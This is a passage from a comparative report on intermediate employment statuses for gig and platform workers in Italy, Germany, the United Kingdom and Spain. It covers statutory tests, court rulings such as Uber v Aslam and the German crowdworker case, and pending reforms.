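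The rules on algorithms apply whatever a worker's employment status. The draft that the government sent to parliament in July, Camera dei deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante recepimento della direttiva (UE) 2024/2831* (2026), covered employees, collaborators and the self-employed. It barred platforms from processing data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting any data while the person was neither working nor offering to work.

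Under the final decree, only a human may close a rider's account, and a closure by an automated system is void. The one exception is that a system may block an account for up to 72 hours for security reasons, such as suspected fraud. Platforms must tell workers and applicants how their systems reach decisions, including how much customer reviews count, and must employ trained staff with the authority to overturn those decisions. If a system discriminates, the platform must correct it or, in serious cases, switch it off.

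Fines run from €3,000 to €10,000, but can reach €60,000 when a violation affects at least 50 workers and concerns a matter as serious as pay or dismissal. For 50 workers, that maximum is €1,200 each.

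## Germany: employee-like persons

Germany's intermediate category is the *arbeitnehmerähnliche Person*, or employee-like person. Before parliament defined the category, the labour courts already heard cases brought by economically dependent self-employed people, and decided who qualified by asking whether a person's social position was comparable to an employee's. In 1974 parliament adopted much of the courts' wording in section 12a of the Collective Agreements Act, which allows unions and clients to set these people's pay and conditions by collective agreement.

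German lawyers call subordination "personal dependence". Employee-like persons lack it because they largely decide when and how they work and are not part of the client's organisation, but they depend on the client for income as much as an employee does.

### The test in section 12a

The definition has four parts:

- The person works under a contract for services or for a specific result, and not under an employment contract.
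- They do the work themselves, largely without employees of their own.
- They are economically dependent, because they work mainly for one client or because more than half of everything they earn from work comes from one client.
- They need social protection in a way comparable to an employee.

The income share is an average, calculated over the last six months if it cannot be predicted, unless a collective agreement sets another period. A freelancer whose main client cuts back its orders can therefore lose the status within months. *Tarifvertragliche Regelungen für arbeitnehmerähnliche Personen nach dem Tarifvertragsgesetz* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, parliament's research service, 2016) adds that the relationship normally has to last for some time. A designer who spends three weeks on one large job for a new client is not dependent on that client, but one who gets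 small jobs every week under a framework contract may be.

Only earnings from work count, so rent and dividends make no difference, much as Davidov would ignore a spouse's wealth. Pay from a second job counts and so lowers the main client's share.

The fourth part of the test is the vaguest. The Federal Labour Court has asked whether the person has to sell their labour to make a living, as employees typically do. The statute sets no earnings ceiling, but the court lets unions and clients write one into their agreements. A broadcaster and a union could therefore exclude a presenter with very high fees from their agreement.

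A lower threshold applies to artists, writers and journalists, and to people who help directly with producing their work, such as sound engineers. They need only a third of their earnings to come from one client. Section 12a excludes commercial agents, and home workers have their own statute.

### Which rights follow

A handful of statutes mention employee-like persons by name, with slightly different definitions, but no general rule gives them a fixed part of employment law. Under these statutes and the case law, they can sue in the labour courts, take the statutory minimum of four weeks' paid holiday, and take leave to care for relatives. The law protects them against discrimination and sexual harassment at work. They are entitled to notice when the contract ends and can demand a written reference. Some federal states also give them paid educational leave.

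The Minimum Wage Act does not apply to employee-like persons. Neither does the law on unfair dismissal, which requires all but small employers to justify a dismissal.

The right to four weeks of paid holiday raises the client's cost per week worked by about 8%, since the client pays for 52 weeks and gets 48 weeks of work. But employee-like persons have no minimum wage, so their holiday pay can be very low. For example, a proofreader who works only for one publisher and is paid by the page might earn €9 for each hour of work. The proofreader would have a right to four weeks off at the same rate, and only a collective agreement could raise that rate.

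Italian firms moved employees into a cheaper status, but German firms have less reason to do so. An employee-like person is a freelancer whose circumstances happen to meet the test, which only adds to the client's costs. A German firm that wants to save money would prefer an ordinary freelancer, ideally one with several other clients.

### Broadcasters and newspapers

Employee-like persons do not register as such, so their collective agreements are easier to count than the people themselves. By February 1978, less than four years after the reform, unions and clients had concluded 20 agreements, according to a resolution in which the Deutscher Bundestag, Germany's parliament, welcomed the result. The agreements covered freelancers at newspapers, at ZDF, a national public broadcaster, and at most of the stations in ARD, the association of regional public broadcasters.

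After that quick start, the agreements hardly spread any further. Almost forty years later, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste found them only among freelancers in public broadcasting and newspapers, and thought this unsurprising because parliament had written the rule mainly for them. It probably also helped that the media had a few large clients, freelancers who stayed for years and unions that already represented their employed colleagues. A translator or van driver who passes the test has the same legal right to collective bargaining, but often has no union that negotiates for freelancers and no client willing to negotiate with one.

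### A courier with three apps

Suppose a self-employed bicycle courier earns €2,000 a month from three delivery apps, with €800 (40%) from the first, €700 (35%) from the second and €500 (25%) from the third. No app pays more than half of the total, so under section 12a the courier is not economically dependent on any of them. Spain's 75% threshold would be even harder to meet. The courier also fails the alternative test, working mainly for one client, if the hours are split in the same way.

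If the third app closes and the courier finds nothing to replace it, income falls to €1,500 and the first app's share rises to 53%, which makes the courier an employee-like person. Conversely, someone who signs up with a third app in case they lose the first can lose the right to paid holiday.

A freelance journalist with the same three shares would be better off, because two of the three newspapers each pay more than a third of the journalist's income, which makes the journalist dependent on both. Parliament gave only people in the media this lower threshold in 1974, because they often divide their work between clients and still need protection.

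One remedy would be to treat the three apps as one client. Section 12a already does this for clients that belong to the same corporate group or to a joint organisation. The rule matters most for ARD, whose stations count as one client. A sound engineer who earns 20% of their income from each of two ARD stations therefore reaches 40%, which is over the threshold for media work. If the courier's first two apps had the same parent company, their joint share would be 75% and the courier would qualify too.

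Rival apps, though, are neither a group nor a joint organisation, so a court would have to stretch the rule or parliament would have to change it. A wider rule would need some limit, because every self-employed person, even a plumber with forty customers, depends on all of their clients taken together. A legislator could limit it to companies that run the same kind of app on similar terms, but would then have to decide who pays. The courier would be due about €1,850 for four weeks' holiday. Splitting this by income share gives roughly €740, €650 and €460, but each company knows only what it has paid the courier, and its share would change whenever the courier worked more for a competitor. The companies would also have to negotiate jointly with a union, or the union would have to reach an agreement with each of them.

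### The crowdworker ruling

In the leading German case on app work, *9 AZR 102/20*, the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) had to classify a man who checked how shops and petrol stations displayed branded goods. Its decision of 1 December 2020 did not depend on section 12a. The company that ran the app sold these checks to manufacturers. It split each order into small jobs, such as photographing a shelf and answering a few questions, and offered them to its registered users, whom it called crowdworkers.

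The man did 2,978 jobs in eleven months. He worked about 20 hours a week and earned €1,749 a month on average, or around €20 an hour before costs. In April 2018, after a disagreement, the company told him by email that it would offer him no more jobs and would delete his account. He sued and lost in two Munich courts.

His contract looked like a self-employed person's. The company did not have to offer him jobs, and he did not have to accept them. He could in theory send his own staff or subcontract the work, and he could decline jobs for weeks without losing his standing in the app. According to the company, he had dropped 17 jobs after accepting them and lost only the fees.

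The Federal Labour Court looked at how the work was done in practice. The man could not use his right to send someone else, because the account was not transferable and the terms of use treated sharing it as abuse or fraud. He therefore had to do the jobs himself. The work was simple, and the app prescribed each step. He could decide little more than whether to take the photographs or ask the questions first. Once he had accepted a job, he usually had two hours to finish it.

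The remaining issue was his freedom to refuse jobs, which had persuaded the lower courts. The Federal Labour Court pointed to the app's incentives. The man's earnings and number of jobs suggest that a single job brought in about €6.50. That isn't worth a long drive, and the app showed jobs up to 50 kilometres away. Five jobs on one route bring in over €30, which may be worth the trip. But the app limited how many jobs a user could hold at once, and the limit rose with the user's level. Users moved up the levels by earning experience points for completed jobs. At level 15, which the man had reached, he could hold 15 jobs at a time and do them in any order.

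Anyone who wanted a reasonable hourly wage therefore had to keep accepting jobs, and had to keep checking the app because the offers depended on the user's current location. The company's managing director had described the levels in court as the "gamification" part of the app. The judges concluded that the company deliberately used the levels to get steady work from people without giving orders, and could plan almost as if it had its own staff.

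The weak point in this reasoning is that the levels were permanent. Foodora's couriers in Toronto risked losing their early choice of shifts if they misbehaved, whereas this man could have stopped for months and come back at level 15. Once he reached a level where the work was profitable, he had less reason to take the next job than the court implies. The prescribed steps and the duty to work in person are stronger evidence of subordination, and the court also relied on those.

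The court treated the case as a choice between an employee and a self-employed entrepreneur. It found that the man was personally dependent, so it did not need to consider the employee-like category, which covers only people who are not. It also stressed that working for one company for a long time creates at most economic dependence, which is not enough to make someone an employee. If he had done the same number of jobs through an app with no levels and looser instructions, he might well have been self-employed, and section 12a would then have applied if the company paid more than half of his earnings.

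Kiel, the presiding judge, has called the app's design an essential element in the finding. A company can redesign an app much faster than a court can decide a case about it. Thüsing (2021), in *Der „gelenkte“ Arbeitnehmer* (the "steered" employee), wrote that the court had redefined who is an employee, with explosive consequences, while Bitkom (2020), the digital industry's association, called the ruling a decision about one individual case. The ruling does contain a general principle, that incentives in an app can amount to subordination even though nobody gives an instruction. But a company with a differently designed app can still argue that the principle does not apply to its own. Courts elsewhere in Europe have moved in a similar direction. Todolí-Signes and Giacumacatos (2025), in *Addressing platform workers' employment misclassification*, found that judges now pay less attention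 to explicit instructions and fixed hours, and more to factors such as ratings and how the platform assigns tasks.

The man gained less from the ruling than the headlines suggested. An email cannot end an employment contract in Germany, so he had remained an employee after April 2018. But during the court case the company also sent a precautionary notice of dismissal, which validly ended the job on 31 July 2019. He had a right to back pay for April to June 2018, based on 20 hours a week. The court refused to calculate it from his old fees, because a freelancer's fee also has to cover risks that an employee does not carry. It sent the case back to Munich to work out the usual wage for such a job. The ruling on his status came two years and five months after his claim, and the amount of back pay was still undecided.

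### Subcontractors and the missing bill

The ruling helps people whom a platform treats as self-employed. Many food delivery riders in Germany already have an employment contract, but with a subcontractor rather than the platform whose app they use.

A rider employed by a small firm that supplies riders to a large platform has a right to the minimum wage, paid holidays and sick pay, but the platform's app assigns the orders. If the firm pays for only six hours of an eight-hour shift, the rider has to claim the other two from the firm, which may have no money or may have closed by the time the case comes to court. The platform can reply that it never had a contract with the rider. A better test of who is an employee would not help in this case, because everyone agrees that the rider is one.

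In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) call this a structural problem of German food delivery and support a ban on subcontracted labour. German politicians call such a ban a *Direktanstellungsgebot*, a duty to employ workers directly. The platform would have to employ its couriers itself, so one company would be responsible for both organising the work and paying for it.

Complaints about subcontracting have grown recently. The Bremer Senat's *Arbeitsbedingungen bei Lieferdiensten* (2026) is the state government's answer to a question from members of Bremen's parliament about riders who received notice in December 2025 while the use of subcontractors and bogus freelancers increased. Losing the job also put most of these riders' residence status in doubt. Fairwork, a research project that rates platforms, reported in 2025 that conditions at seven well-known platforms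 in Germany had worsened on all five of its standards. In Wahmkow's *Fairwork-Bericht zu Plattformunternehmen* (2026), Fairwork's German project leader says that all transparency disappears once subcontractors are involved.

The meat industry is the model for a ban. After years of scandals over conditions in slaughterhouses, a 2020 law required meat companies to employ the people who slaughter and cut up the animals. According to a motion in the Bundestag to extend the duty to food delivery, the law has made it possible to check working hours and enforce the minimum wage. In January 2026 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint against the law. Sell (2026), in *Die Essenslieferdienste waren auf der Tagesordnung im Bundesrat*, reports that the lawyers Anneliese Kärcher and Manfred Walser, responding to the decision, think a similar duty would be lawful for parcel delivery, where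 they see comparable conditions. Sell also cites Stefan Greiner, a labour lawyer in Bonn, who says the decision has limited legal content and fears it will encourage politicians to dictate how companies in other industries organise themselves.

The federal government is divided too. Labour minister Bärbel Bas has said a ban might be the only effective instrument, but her ministry warned of considerable obstacles in the constitution and in EU law, according to a parliamentary question in the Deutscher Bundestag. Because subcontracting is legal in principle, the ministry thinks a ban could only be a last resort, backed by solid evidence of systematic violations. Such evidence built up over many years in the meat industry, but it is harder to collect in food delivery because of the same opacity that makes subcontracting a problem there.

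The EU's Platform Work Directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write its rules into national law. Germany was the only country to abstain when governments adopted it in October 2024, because its coalition could not agree (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026). The states' labour ministers had sent the federal government a long list of demands about platform work as early as December 2016, and in November 2025 a majority of them called for a requirement that food delivery workers be employed directly. In July 2026 Saarland and Lower Saxony put a motion to the Bundesrat (2026), the chamber of the state governments, requesting a draft bill that would transpose the directive and include that requirement. They also requested a review of whether the rules that protect parcel couriers could cover meal delivery. By the autumn the Bundesrat had called on the government to present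 a bill before the deadline.

On 26 November the public broadcaster rbb reported in *Deutschland verfehlt EU-Frist für besseren Schutz von Lieferfahrern* that the labour ministry had not even finished a first draft of the bill. The ministry said internal consultations were under way and a draft would follow soon, but gave no date.

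## United Kingdom: worker status

In British employment law, the term "worker" covers both employees and an intermediate group, whom lawyers call limb (b) workers after paragraph (b) of section 230(3) of the Employment Rights Act 1996. Unlike Germany's employee-like persons, limb (b) workers don't have to earn any particular share of their income from one client. But they must be obliged to do the work themselves, and that requirement mattered more than anything the app did in the leading British case on food delivery.

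UK employment law distinguishes employees, limb (b) workers and the self-employed. Limb (b) workers have only a core set of the rights employees have. The official guidance, *Employment status and employment rights*, says this middle status is meant to protect people in dependent working relationships who are not employees. In a parliamentary debate in April 2026, one speaker said that telling the three statuses apart can be tricky and that people have had to rely on court cases to find the boundaries (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

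### The words of the definition

Limb (b) covers anyone with a contract, other than an employment contract, in which they undertake "to do or perform personally any work or services" for the other party. It does not apply if the other party is "a client or customer" of a profession or business that the person runs.

The contract can be written, oral or implied from what the two sides do, but it must be with the firm the person is claiming against. An electrician who finds customers through a directory works for those customers, so the directory owes the electrician no holiday pay. Uber argued that it was like the directory and that its drivers worked for their passengers.

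The word "personally" excludes people who have only promised that the work will get done. Many contracts contain some right to send a substitute, and the courts look at how wide that right is. In the Pimlico Plumbers case (2018), the UK Supreme Court saw a plumber's right to pass a job to another of the firm's plumbers as much like swapping a shift, and ruled that he was a worker. In *Stuart Delivery Ltd v Warren Augustine*, the Court of Appeal ruled that a moped courier was a worker because, although he could release a time slot through the app for other couriers to take, he had to work it himself if nobody did. Someone who can send any qualified substitute whenever they like is normally not providing personal service.

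To decide whether a business is a person's client or customer, judges often ask whether the person offers services to the world at large or works as an integral part of the business. In 2012 the Court of Appeal held that a family doctor who also did hair transplants for a private clinic was the clinic's worker. He ran a medical practice of his own, but the clinic was not one of its customers. The German courier with three apps, who missed the 50% threshold at each, could be a limb (b) worker for all three in Britain.

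### An old phrase with a new use

The intermediate category developed through a series of statutes, not from a plan by Parliament to create one. The Supreme Court's Pimlico judgment traces the wording to older statutes, including an 1875 law on disputes between employers and workmen, which covered contracts "personally to execute any work or labour". The Industrial Relations Act 1971 excluded work for a "professional client". The Wages Act 1986, which restricted deductions from pay, introduced the current wording about clients and customers, and the 1996 Act copied it.

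The legal definition of "worker" had mostly governed deductions from pay. It became important in 1998, when Parliament used it for the new national minimum wage and ministers used it for the rules on working time and paid holiday. The minimum wage and paid holiday were the two most expensive rights people could have without being employees.

In 2001 an appeal tribunal considered whether self-employed carpenters on a building site could claim holiday pay. It said limb (b) lowers the "pass-mark" for people who fall short of employee status but are in much the same economic position as employees. Courts still look at the same kinds of evidence for both statuses, such as control and integration, but require less of it for limb (b).

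### Rights and what they cost

Limb (b) workers are entitled to the minimum wage, 5.6 weeks of paid holiday a year, rest breaks and a limit on weekly hours. They are protected against unauthorised deductions from pay and retaliation for whistleblowing. Employers must enrol them in a workplace pension if they earn enough, and their unions can apply for recognition.

Limb (b) workers have no protection against ordinary unfair dismissal, and no right to redundancy pay, minimum notice or maternity leave. A company can therefore close a driver's account for a poor reason, unless that reason is itself unlawful, such as the driver's race or union membership. Drivers in British Columbia, who also have an intermediate legal status, can take a dispute over a closed account to an arbitrator.

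Tax law has no middle category and generally treats limb (b) workers as self-employed, so the firm pays no employer's National Insurance, the main British social contribution. The table compares the cost of a full-time job at £25,000 a year, just over the 2026 minimum wage of £12.71 an hour. It leaves out sick pay and the cost of dismissals.

| | Employee | Limb (b) worker | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
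| Annual pay or fee | £25,000 | £25,000 | £25,000 |
| Employer's National Insurance | £3,000 | none | none |
| Minimum pension contribution | £563 | £563 | none |
| Total cost | £28,563 | £25,563 | £25,000 |
| Weeks worked | 46.4 | 46.4 | 52 |
| Cost per week worked | £616 | £551 | £481 |

A firm saves about 11% per week worked by using a limb (b) worker instead of an employee, and a further 13% by using a self-employed person. It can save more by paying the self-employed person less than the minimum wage. British firms therefore have a reason to move people from employee to worker status and from worker status to self-employment, whereas a German firm gains nothing by making someone employee-like.

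The Employment Rights Act 2025 will widen the gap between employees and limb (b) workers. From January 2027, it cuts the qualifying period for protection against unfair dismissal from two years to six months, but only for employees.

### Uber v Aslam

Yaseen Aslam, James Farrar and several other former Uber drivers in London claimed the minimum wage and holiday pay. Uber had offered rides in the city since 2012. Its contracts described each trip as an agreement between driver and passenger, with Uber as the booking agent and supplier of the app. Uber collected the fare and kept a commission, which was 20% for many of the drivers.

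An employment tribunal ruled for the drivers in October 2016. It called the idea that Uber's London business was a mosaic of 30,000 small firms "faintly ridiculous". The tribunal relied broadly on the drivers' lack of control over fares and the control Uber exercised through the app, according to Employment Cases Update's *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others*. Uber lost two appeals before the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed its last one on 19 February 2021.

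The argument was about whom the drivers worked for. If they worked for passengers, they had no contract to work for Uber and limb (b) could not apply. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, stressed five features of the work:

- Uber set the fares, and drivers could not charge more.
- Uber wrote the contract terms, and drivers could only accept them.
- Drivers who were logged in had limited freedom to refuse trips. Uber did not tell them the destination until they picked the passenger up, and it logged them out for ten minutes if they turned down too many.
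- Uber controlled how they did the work, mainly through passenger ratings. A driver with a low average got warnings and could eventually lose the account.
- Uber kept contact between driver and passenger to a minimum, so that drivers could not build up customers of their own.

As a result, drivers could earn more only by working longer hours. Davidov had reached the same conclusion about them, and the Ontario board found the same about Foodora's couriers.

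Uber's lawyers argued that the court should start with the written contract, as courts do in most commercial disputes. Lord Leggatt disagreed, reasoning that Parliament created the rights to a minimum wage and paid holiday to protect people who are too weak to bargain for decent terms. The same weakness lets a firm write whatever it likes into the contract, so if judges started there, the firm would in effect decide whether the statute applied to it. The 1996 Act also voids any agreement that tries to exclude its protections.

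The Supreme Court's Uber ruling went further than its 2011 ruling about car valeters, which let judges disregard written terms that did not match the true agreement. After Uber, drivers did not first have to show that the paperwork was false.

The court also had to decide which hours counted as work. Uber argued that drivers worked only while carrying passengers. The court upheld the tribunal's view that they were working whenever they were in their licensed territory, had the app switched on and were ready and willing to take trips, as CMS's *The Supreme Court rules that Uber drivers are workers* (2021) reports. It treated the drivers' freedom to take work from other operators while waiting as largely theoretical, because there was no evidence for it. The ruling left open which company, if any, must pay for waiting time when a driver does run several ride-hailing apps at once.

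Uber first responded that the ruling affected only "a small group of drivers using the Uber app in 2016", according to Stevens & Bolton's *Landmark ruling for gig economy*. It said it had changed its business since then, for instance by showing drivers the price and destination in advance. A month later it agreed to treat all of its more than 70,000 British drivers as workers. They got holiday pay and a pension, but Uber guaranteed the minimum wage only from when a driver accepted a trip until it ended.

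A driver who is logged in for ten hours and on trips for six is owed at least £127.10 at the 2026 rate under the court's method, and £76.26 under Uber's. Uber can argue that the ruling on waiting time depended on the facts of 2016, and a driver who disagrees has to sue. It took until November 2024 for an employment tribunal to rule that drivers for Bolt, a rival app, were workers too.

### The Deliveroo riders

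In November 2016 the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain asked Deliveroo to recognise it as the union for riders in Camden and Kentish Town, in north London. Deliveroo refused, and the union applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order recognition. The committee can do so only for workers, and the definition of a worker in trade union law also requires personal service.

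While the application was pending, Deliveroo gave its riders a new contract with a clause that let them send almost anyone in their place, before or after accepting an order. The committee heard evidence that some riders had done so. In November 2017 it ruled that the clause was genuine, and called this the "central and insuperable difficulty" for the union.

The union could continue only by arguing that Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to form and join trade unions, covered the riders. The UK Supreme Court decided the final appeal in *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023). Article 11's union rights depend on an employment relationship, and the justices used indicators that the ILO had recommended in 2006 to help decide whether the riders had one.

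The Supreme Court thought Deliveroo riders' right to send a substitute was "totally inconsistent" with an employment relationship. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *No collective bargaining rights for Deliveroo drivers* (2023) lists the other facts the court considered. Deliveroo did not check on substitutes or criticise riders for using them, and it did not end riders' contracts for refusing too many orders. Riders could also work for its competitors.

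The union would have lost even if the riders had been in an employment relationship, because the court held that Article 11 does not require a state to make companies negotiate with a union, according to BIICL's *Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee*.

| | Uber drivers, London, 2016 | Deliveroo riders, Camden, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the pay? | Uber | Deliveroo |
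| Who wrote the contract? | Uber | Deliveroo |
| Who chose which jobs to offer? | Uber's app | Deliveroo's app |
| Was there a penalty for refusing jobs? | Warnings, then a ten-minute lockout | No |
| Could they work for rivals? | Yes | Yes |
| Could they send someone else? | No | Yes, almost anyone |
| Result | Limb (b) workers | Not workers |

Uber drivers and Deliveroo riders differed in their freedom to refuse jobs as well as in their right to send someone else, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of substitution. But the committee that examined Deliveroo's case treated substitution as decisive. If the contract had required riders to make the deliveries themselves, the union would have had a strong case, because Deliveroo set the pay and its app distributed the work much as Uber's did.

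Few Deliveroo riders used the substitution clause. A rider who never sends a substitute does the same work as one who isn't allowed to, and depends on the app just as much. Germany's Federal Labour Court disregarded a similar right because the crowdworker couldn't use it in practice. Deliveroo's riders could use theirs, which makes the British decision easier to defend as a finding of fact. Under that decision, though, firms can still avoid worker status by allowing substitutes, and they lose very little control by doing so. Uber treats its drivers as workers and its food delivery couriers, who may use substitutes, as self-employed.

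The EU's Court of Justice had already given firms some encouragement in April 2020, when it answered questions from a Watford tribunal about a courier for the parcel company Yodel. The courier could subcontract deliveries, turn parcels down, set a daily maximum and deliver for competitors. The court said that someone with this much freedom is not a worker under the EU's rules on working time, as long as the independence is real and the person does not in fact work under the company's direction. It left the tribunal to check those conditions.

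The two groups' pay is closer in practice than the rulings suggest. In 2022 Deliveroo signed a voluntary agreement with the GMB, a large general union, which guarantees riders at least the minimum wage plus their costs while they are on an order. Like Uber's drivers, they are not paid for time spent waiting for work. However, the drivers can enforce their minimum wage and holiday pay in a tribunal, while the riders' guarantee lasts only as long as Deliveroo agrees to it.

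People without permission to work in Britain have recently used the right to send a substitute to deliver food on other people's accounts. From October 2026, the government extended the duty to check a person's right to work to companies that use contractors and subcontractors, according to EIN's *Government announces new Right to Work and Right to Rent measures*. A platform that has to check every substitute must know who is delivering, but this may not change the riders' status. The courts have allowed firms to insist on a qualified substitute without creating a duty of personal service, and a firm could describe the check as the same kind of condition.

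### Nine years of reviews

Governments have long known about these difficulties. The UK government's *Employment Status Review* set out how the framework had evolved and what constrained any reform. Then in 2016 the prime minister, Theresa May, asked Matthew Taylor, a former adviser to Tony Blair, to review modern employment practices. His report of July 2017 made 53 recommendations. He wanted to keep three statuses but rename limb (b) workers "dependent contractors", the term Arthurs had used in Canada. He also wanted the law to give more weight to control and less to a right to send a substitute.

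Later that year two parliamentary committees proposed that people in companies with a large self-employed workforce should count as workers by default. Personnel Today reported that the committees wanted the statute to emphasise control and supervision "rather than a narrow focus on substitution".

In 2018 the UK government endorsed the aim of Taylor's review and accepted some recommendations at once. Its business department, BEIS, launched a consultation on employment status. The response, BEIS (2022), came four years later, and ministers decided to keep the three statuses unchanged. Deloitte's *Government decided against introduction of employment status legislation* gives the reasons. Most respondents agreed that the system had problems, but some worried that new statutory tests would be too rigid for new business models. Ministers thought the three statuses gave useful flexibility, and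 that reform would bring cost and uncertainty while firms were still recovering from the pandemic. They published guidance instead.

Labour won the 2024 election with a more radical plan to consult on a single status of worker. The UK government's *Next Steps to Make Work Pay* took up the plan that October. A single status would leave two categories, workers and the self-employed, according to CIPD's *Tracking UK law changes under the Employment Rights Act 2025*. Limb (b) workers would gain protection against unfair dismissal, and firms could no longer save money by using them in place of employees.

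Under a single status, the boundary with self-employment would matter much more. In the worked example, accepting that a self-employed courier is a limb (b) worker raises a firm's cost by about 15% per week worked. A single status would also expose the firm to claims for unfair dismissal and redundancy pay, giving it more reason to contest the courier's claim or write a substitution clause. A middle status lets tribunals side with the courier at less cost to the firm, but it adds a second boundary to argue about.

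Fabian Society (2024), a report by a Labour-affiliated think tank, examined merging limb (b) workers with employees. It treated the merger as part of a wider need for better employment rights and enforcement.

### The consultation of October 2026

Labour's consultation was slow to appear. In December 2025 Andy McDonald, an early architect of the party's employment rights plans, said that every delay harmed people stuck in bogus self-employment (New Statesman, 2025). The proposals the government published on 14 October 2026 did not include a single status, which the law firm Osborne Clarke says remains a longer-term goal.

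*Make Work Pay* (2026), from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, proposes putting less emphasis on personal service, improving compliance and strengthening protections for the self-employed. It is open for responses until 8 January 2027.

Under the new test, as Osborne Clarke explains it, a tribunal would ask whether a person provides services personally "and/or" is under a significant level of direction or control. Control could therefore make someone a worker even if the contract contains a genuine right to send a substitute. It would also matter less whether work that a person hands to an AI agent counts as personal service. The exclusion for clients and customers would stay.

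This is close to what Taylor and the two committees had recommended nine years earlier. It would remove the obstacle that defeated Deliveroo's riders, but a tribunal would still have to find significant control. The union could point out that Deliveroo sets the pay rates and distributes orders through its app, and Deliveroo would reply that riders can ignore every order without a penalty. The dispute would shift from the contract to the design of the app, which was also the issue in the German crowdworker case.

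The government also proposes a presumption of worker status in tribunals. Currently, a courier who claims holiday pay has to prove they are a worker. Under the proposal, the company would have to prove the courier is not one, though the courier would still have to show the holiday pay was wrong. The presumption would not extend to employee status, whereas the EU's directive presumes an employment relationship.

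Another proposal would let tribunals impose an extra penalty on a company that denies someone's status after an earlier ruling about colleagues in broadly similar circumstances. Had this rule existed in 2021, it would have been riskier for Uber to insist that its defeat concerned only a few drivers from 2016. The government is also asking whether the Fair Work Agency, its new enforcement body, should bring status cases or help people to bring them, and whether to offer an online tool that gives a non-binding answer about a person's status.

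Genuinely self-employed people would get more limited protections. Some would be entitled to a written statement of the work, its expected duration, the payment and how either side can end the contract. The government is also considering wider rules against blacklisting and protection for people who act to avoid serious danger at work. Health and safety is a current issue for delivery riders. In *Delivery Services* (2026), a UK Parliament answer from 25 November, a minister accepted that many riders are self-employed and said that those who bring their own vehicles are responsible for keeping them safe.

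### Who would gain

Jones (2026) reports in *Reynolds vows to close bogus self-employment loophole* that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told Labour's conference in September that closing loopholes around bogus self-employment would give up to 100,000 more people the minimum wage and holiday pay. That maximum is roughly 2% of Britain's self-employed, and slightly more than the number of drivers Uber alone reclassified after one court case.

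Nobody knows how many limb (b) workers there are, because the main labour force survey asks people whether they are employees or self-employed and has no option for the status in between. The TUC, the federation of trade unions, counted 4 million people in insecure work in 2024, but its figure also covers low-paid self-employed people and some employees.

The Communication Workers Union, which represents postal workers, called the consultation a significant win in *Ending Bogus Self-Employment* (CWU Eastern No5 Branch, 2026). The union's main complaint is that Royal Mail, which employs its staff directly, pays around £600 million a year in employer's National Insurance, while most of its competitors, the union says, pay none.

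The proposals alone would not fix that, because they would change employment rights but not the separate tests for tax and social security. A parcel company whose couriers became limb (b) workers would owe them the minimum wage and paid holiday, but it would still owe no National Insurance. In the worked example, its weekly cost would rise from £481 to £551, compared with £616 for a competitor with employees, so it would keep nearly half of its cost advantage.

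Employers' reactions have been more muted so far. Reynolds said businesses repeatedly raised the problem with him. Osborne Clarke advises companies to check whether their substitution clauses match reality and to keep evidence for their status decisions. Law360's *UK Seeks To Make Worker Status Harder To Deny* suggests that the changes could encourage group claims against gig economy companies. IPSE, which represents freelancers, responded to Labour's earlier plan by asking for a simpler and fairer way for self-employed people to prove that they are in business on their own account. A presumption of worker status could make that harder, and cautious clients may avoid freelancers whose independence they might later have to prove.

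The postal union expects a bill in the next King's Speech, in which the government announces its plans for a session of Parliament. The government has not confirmed when any change would take effect.

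## Spain: the economically dependent self-employed worker (TRADE)

In July 2007 the Spanish parliament passed Law 20/2007 on self-employed work, which created the category of *trabajador autónomo económicamente dependiente* (TRADE), or economically dependent self-employed worker. British tribunals decide case by case who counts as a worker, but the Spanish parliament tried to define the category in the statute. A TRADE must earn at least 75% of their income from one client and meet five further conditions.

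Parliament explained its reasons in the law's preamble (BOE, 2007). In 2004 Spain had 285,600 self-employed people without staff who worked for a single client, a third more than in 2001. Parliament wanted to protect them but feared that firms would misuse the new status, as had happened with Italy's collaborators. It therefore made the definition "very restrictive" and hoped to remove the grey areas around it.

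### Who qualifies

TRADE workers must work personally and mainly for one client, and at least 75% of their income from work and business must come from that client. A van driver with an income of €30,000 needs €22,500 from one firm. Article 11.2 adds five conditions, which must all hold at once:

- They have no employees and subcontract nothing, for this client or any other. (They may hire one person in a few situations, such as parental leave.)
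- They do not work in the same way as the client's own employees.
- They have their own equipment, independent of the client's, if equipment matters economically in that line of work.
- They organise the work by their own criteria, although the client may give technical instructions.
- Their pay depends on the result of the work, and they bear the business risk.

People who run a shop or an office open to the public cannot qualify, and neither can professionals who practise in a partnership.

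The income threshold and the other conditions are hard to meet together. A driver who gets nearly all of his income from one haulage firm easily meets the threshold, but a firm that provides so much of a person's work usually wants a say in how he does it. If it tells him when to load and has him drive the same rounds as its employees, he fails the second and fourth conditions and is probably an employee. Parliament intended this, stating in the preamble that economic dependence must never involve dependence in how the work is organised.

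Clients and TRADE workers must put their contract in writing and register it at a public office. A 2009 decree, BOE (2009), repeated the 75% rule and set out the details of the contract. According to guidance slides from Ministerio de Trabajo e Inmigración, then the labour ministry, both sides must declare in the contract that all the conditions of Article 11.2 hold. The worker must also state that he or she depends on the client, and can have this status with only one client at a time.

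### The rights

TRADE workers may take 18 working days off a year, compared with about 22 for employees. The statute does not require the client to pay for those days. Someone who earns €100 a day therefore loses €1,800 by taking all 18, whereas a German employee-like person would get holiday pay.

The contract or a collective agreement sets the working hours and weekly rest. Work beyond the agreed hours is voluntary and, without a collective agreement, is limited to 30% of those hours. TRADE workers may stop work because of illness or a family emergency, and a client who ends the contract without a justified reason owes them compensation. They can take disputes to the labour courts but have no right to the minimum wage.

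The law also allows "agreements of professional interest", which a union or an association of the self-employed negotiates with a company. These can cover working time, place of work and general terms, but they bind only the signatories and those of their members who expressly consent. The company can still offer worse terms to workers who haven't joined or consented, whereas an ordinary Spanish collective agreement would cover everyone in the company or industry. The law's preamble describes the agreements as something other than collective bargaining, and they must also comply with competition law. UPTA (2025), an association of the self-employed, says they affect thousands of TRADE workers.

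### Why so few people hold the status

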